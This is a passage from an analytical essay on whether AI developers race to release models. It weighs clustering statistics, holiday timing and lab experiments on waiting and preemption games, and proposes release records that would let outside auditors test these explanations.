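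If the cluster must include one release from each of four named developers, the chance of such a cluster in a year falls to about 15%. This assumes that each developer releases a model every 56 days on average, which gives the same overall pace. The result also depends on the list used. The list of 29 releases excludes xAI, so the November cluster would contain at most three releases. At that list's pace of roughly one release every three to four weeks, three would fall within twelve days by chance about once a year.

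The November 2025 releases are therefore weak evidence of a race. Anyone testing for clustering should choose the developers, releases and window length before looking at the dates.

### Other reasons to release together

Even if releases clustered more than chance would predict, this would not be clear evidence of preemption. In Qi's model of a race between two firms, there is a long gap between releases unless something holds both firms back. A shared supply of new chips could also lead several developers to finish training at about the same time, even if they were not racing.

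Developers may also time releases to fixed dates. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that Chinese developers now release models around the Lunar New Year, when people in China spend a lot of time online, and that each developer expects the others to do the same. Its examples from early 2026 include ByteDance's Doubao 2.0, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which was released on February 16. The paper also lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the holiday is a less obvious reason for the timing of those releases. The argument is plausible but untested. The holiday falls between late January and late February, so releases that moved with it from year to year would be good evidence. Developers' conferences allow a similar check because their dates are known months ahead.

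Developers might also keep finished models in reserve and release them when a rival moves ahead. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 and overtook it on a leading index. This sequence fits the idea, but no public evidence confirms that Anthropic held the model back. At the 2026 pace, the chance that at least one flagship model follows any given release within a week is about 58%, so the short gap is unsurprising even without a reserve. Holding a model in reserve also differs from preemption, because the developer responds to a rival's release instead of trying to come before it.

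### Experiments on waiting

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden readiness dates because the researcher knows when each person should act. In *Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009), people chose when to pay a fixed cost for an investment whose value changed randomly. The working paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), gives the details.

Each of 69 students played 80 paid rounds. In each round, the value of an investment started at its cost and changed five times a second. A student who invested earned the value minus the cost, but the opportunity could vanish at any moment. This risk took the place of discounting. The best rule was to invest once the value exceeded the cost by a certain percentage, called the premium. Four groups faced different volatilities, drifts and chances of expiry.

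| Group | Best premium | Average premium, first 20 rounds | Average premium, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Medium A | 49% | 26% | 37% |
| Medium B | 50% | 31% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 48% | 80% |

In 56% of rounds, the opportunity expired before the student invested. Patient students lost more opportunities, so averaging only the investments students made would make them seem hastier than they were. The table's estimates correct for this.

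Students in all but the low group began by investing much too early and then learned to wait longer. The two medium groups still reached only about three quarters of the best premium. The high group's average was correct by the end, but its members differed so widely that many were not close to the best rule. Oprea and colleagues found that students waited longer after investing too early and less time after missing an opportunity.

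An AI developer has far fewer chances to learn than the students had. Anthropic released four Opus models between November 2025 and July 2026, and at that pace 80 releases would take more than 13 years. The students could also watch the value after they had invested, so they saw what waiting would have earned. A developer that releases early doesn't find out what another quarter of testing would have revealed, unless the harm appears in use. The students' early impatience may therefore be a better guide to how developers behave than their later improvement.

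The experiment also concerns a value that everyone can see. It tests McDonald and Siegel's trigger, which suits uncertain demand, rather than the decision to wait for a safety test.

### Experiments on racing

In *Preemption Games* (2010), Anderson, Friedman and Oprea added rivals to the same task. According to the 2008 working paper of the same name, 72 students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three, then 10 more alone. In the groups, the first to invest took the whole payoff. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80, and the computer formed new groups every round.

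Half the students faced conditions in which a lone investor should wait for a premium of about 50%, and the other half faced conditions that called for a premium of about 80%. Investing alone, the two groups invested at median values of about 80 and 87 respectively. With two rivals, both medians fell to about 66 or 67. The difference in conditions clearly affected when students invested alone but, as the theory predicts, had no detectable effect when they competed.

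The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time and the one with the highest cost less than 5%. The theory also predicts that students with higher costs will accept smaller margins, but most of the evidence suggests that they used roughly the same margin whatever their cost. Margins shrank with experience. In the rounds where the value rose highest, which give the clearest measurements, the fitted average margin fell over 25 rounds from about 7 points to 4 in one half of the sample and from 8 to under 3 in the other.

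Practice thus made people more patient when they played alone and less patient when they competed. This is the most useful result for AI, because it suggests that experience alone will not slow a race. But the experiment exaggerates the pressure on an AI developer in some ways. Its losers got nothing, while a developer that comes second can still sell its model. The students also met new rivals each round, so they could not build trust or punish anyone for rushing, as a few developers that compete for years might. The experiment also understates the problem, because the students' haste harmed nobody outside the game, while a rushed AI release could.

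### Evidence on patching speed

The best field evidence is still the finding by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues that disclosing a software flaw speeds up its repair. The published version of their study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), combines records from CERT, which coordinates the reporting of security flaws, and SecurityFocus, a public database of such flaws. At any given moment, disclosure makes a company that hasn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so.

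If a company would otherwise have a 10% chance of releasing a patch each week, disclosure would raise that chance to about 24% and cut the average wait from ten weeks to about four. Companies also responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, and open-source projects were faster than companies with closed code. A second public dataset gave consistent results. The data are observational, so the disclosed flaws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the speed of repair.

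In Buhai's model, a firm patches when its technology falls to a trigger level, regardless of what it has recently published. But evidence from software suggests that publicity can lead firms to patch sooner. A firm that patches after a major AI release may therefore be responding to users' public complaints, as OpenAI was when it corrected GPT-4o within days.

The effect probably has the same direction in AI, because AI developers also care about their customers and reputations, but its size may differ. Developers can change a hosted model overnight, which leaves less time to save, and some faults in AI models have no known fix, so publicizing them won't produce one.

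### Records that would help most

The most valuable missing fact is the date each model first met its developer's own conditions for release. With both this date and the release date, outsiders could distinguish between explanations that now look the same to them.

| Explanation | When models become ready | How long they then wait |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Independently of rivals | Less when a rival is close to release |
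| Models held in reserve | Well before release | Until soon after a rival's release |
| Shared hardware | At about the same time at several developers | About as long as usual |
| Holidays and conferences | Independently of rivals | Until a date known in advance |
| Chance | Independently of rivals | With no relation to rivals' dates |

A developer can influence its readiness date by adding or dropping conditions, so the record should include the conditions as they stood before testing began.

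Developers should also log the reason for each delay on the day they decide on it, before they know how outsiders will react. Delays caused by a failed test, a government request, a rival's plans or a shortage of computers need different models to explain them. Shortages are a real possibility, since Moonshot could not serve all its new subscribers and had to stop accepting more within days of releasing Kimi K3.

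Records of finished models that a developer never released would show whether waiting for tests changes its decisions. In the running example, a developer that waits for the imperfect test should shelve 22% of its models. Under the example's assumptions, the chance that it would release all 20 models it delayed for testing is less than 1%. If it did release all 20, either its models are much safer than it believed or it is not using the test results to decide what to release.

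To test Buhai's predictions, researchers would also need the dates of unpublished test results, any announced quiet periods, and the developer's own label for each update. Rivals could exploit some of this information before a launch, so an outside auditor could collect it at the time and publish it a year later, when most of the models would already have successors.
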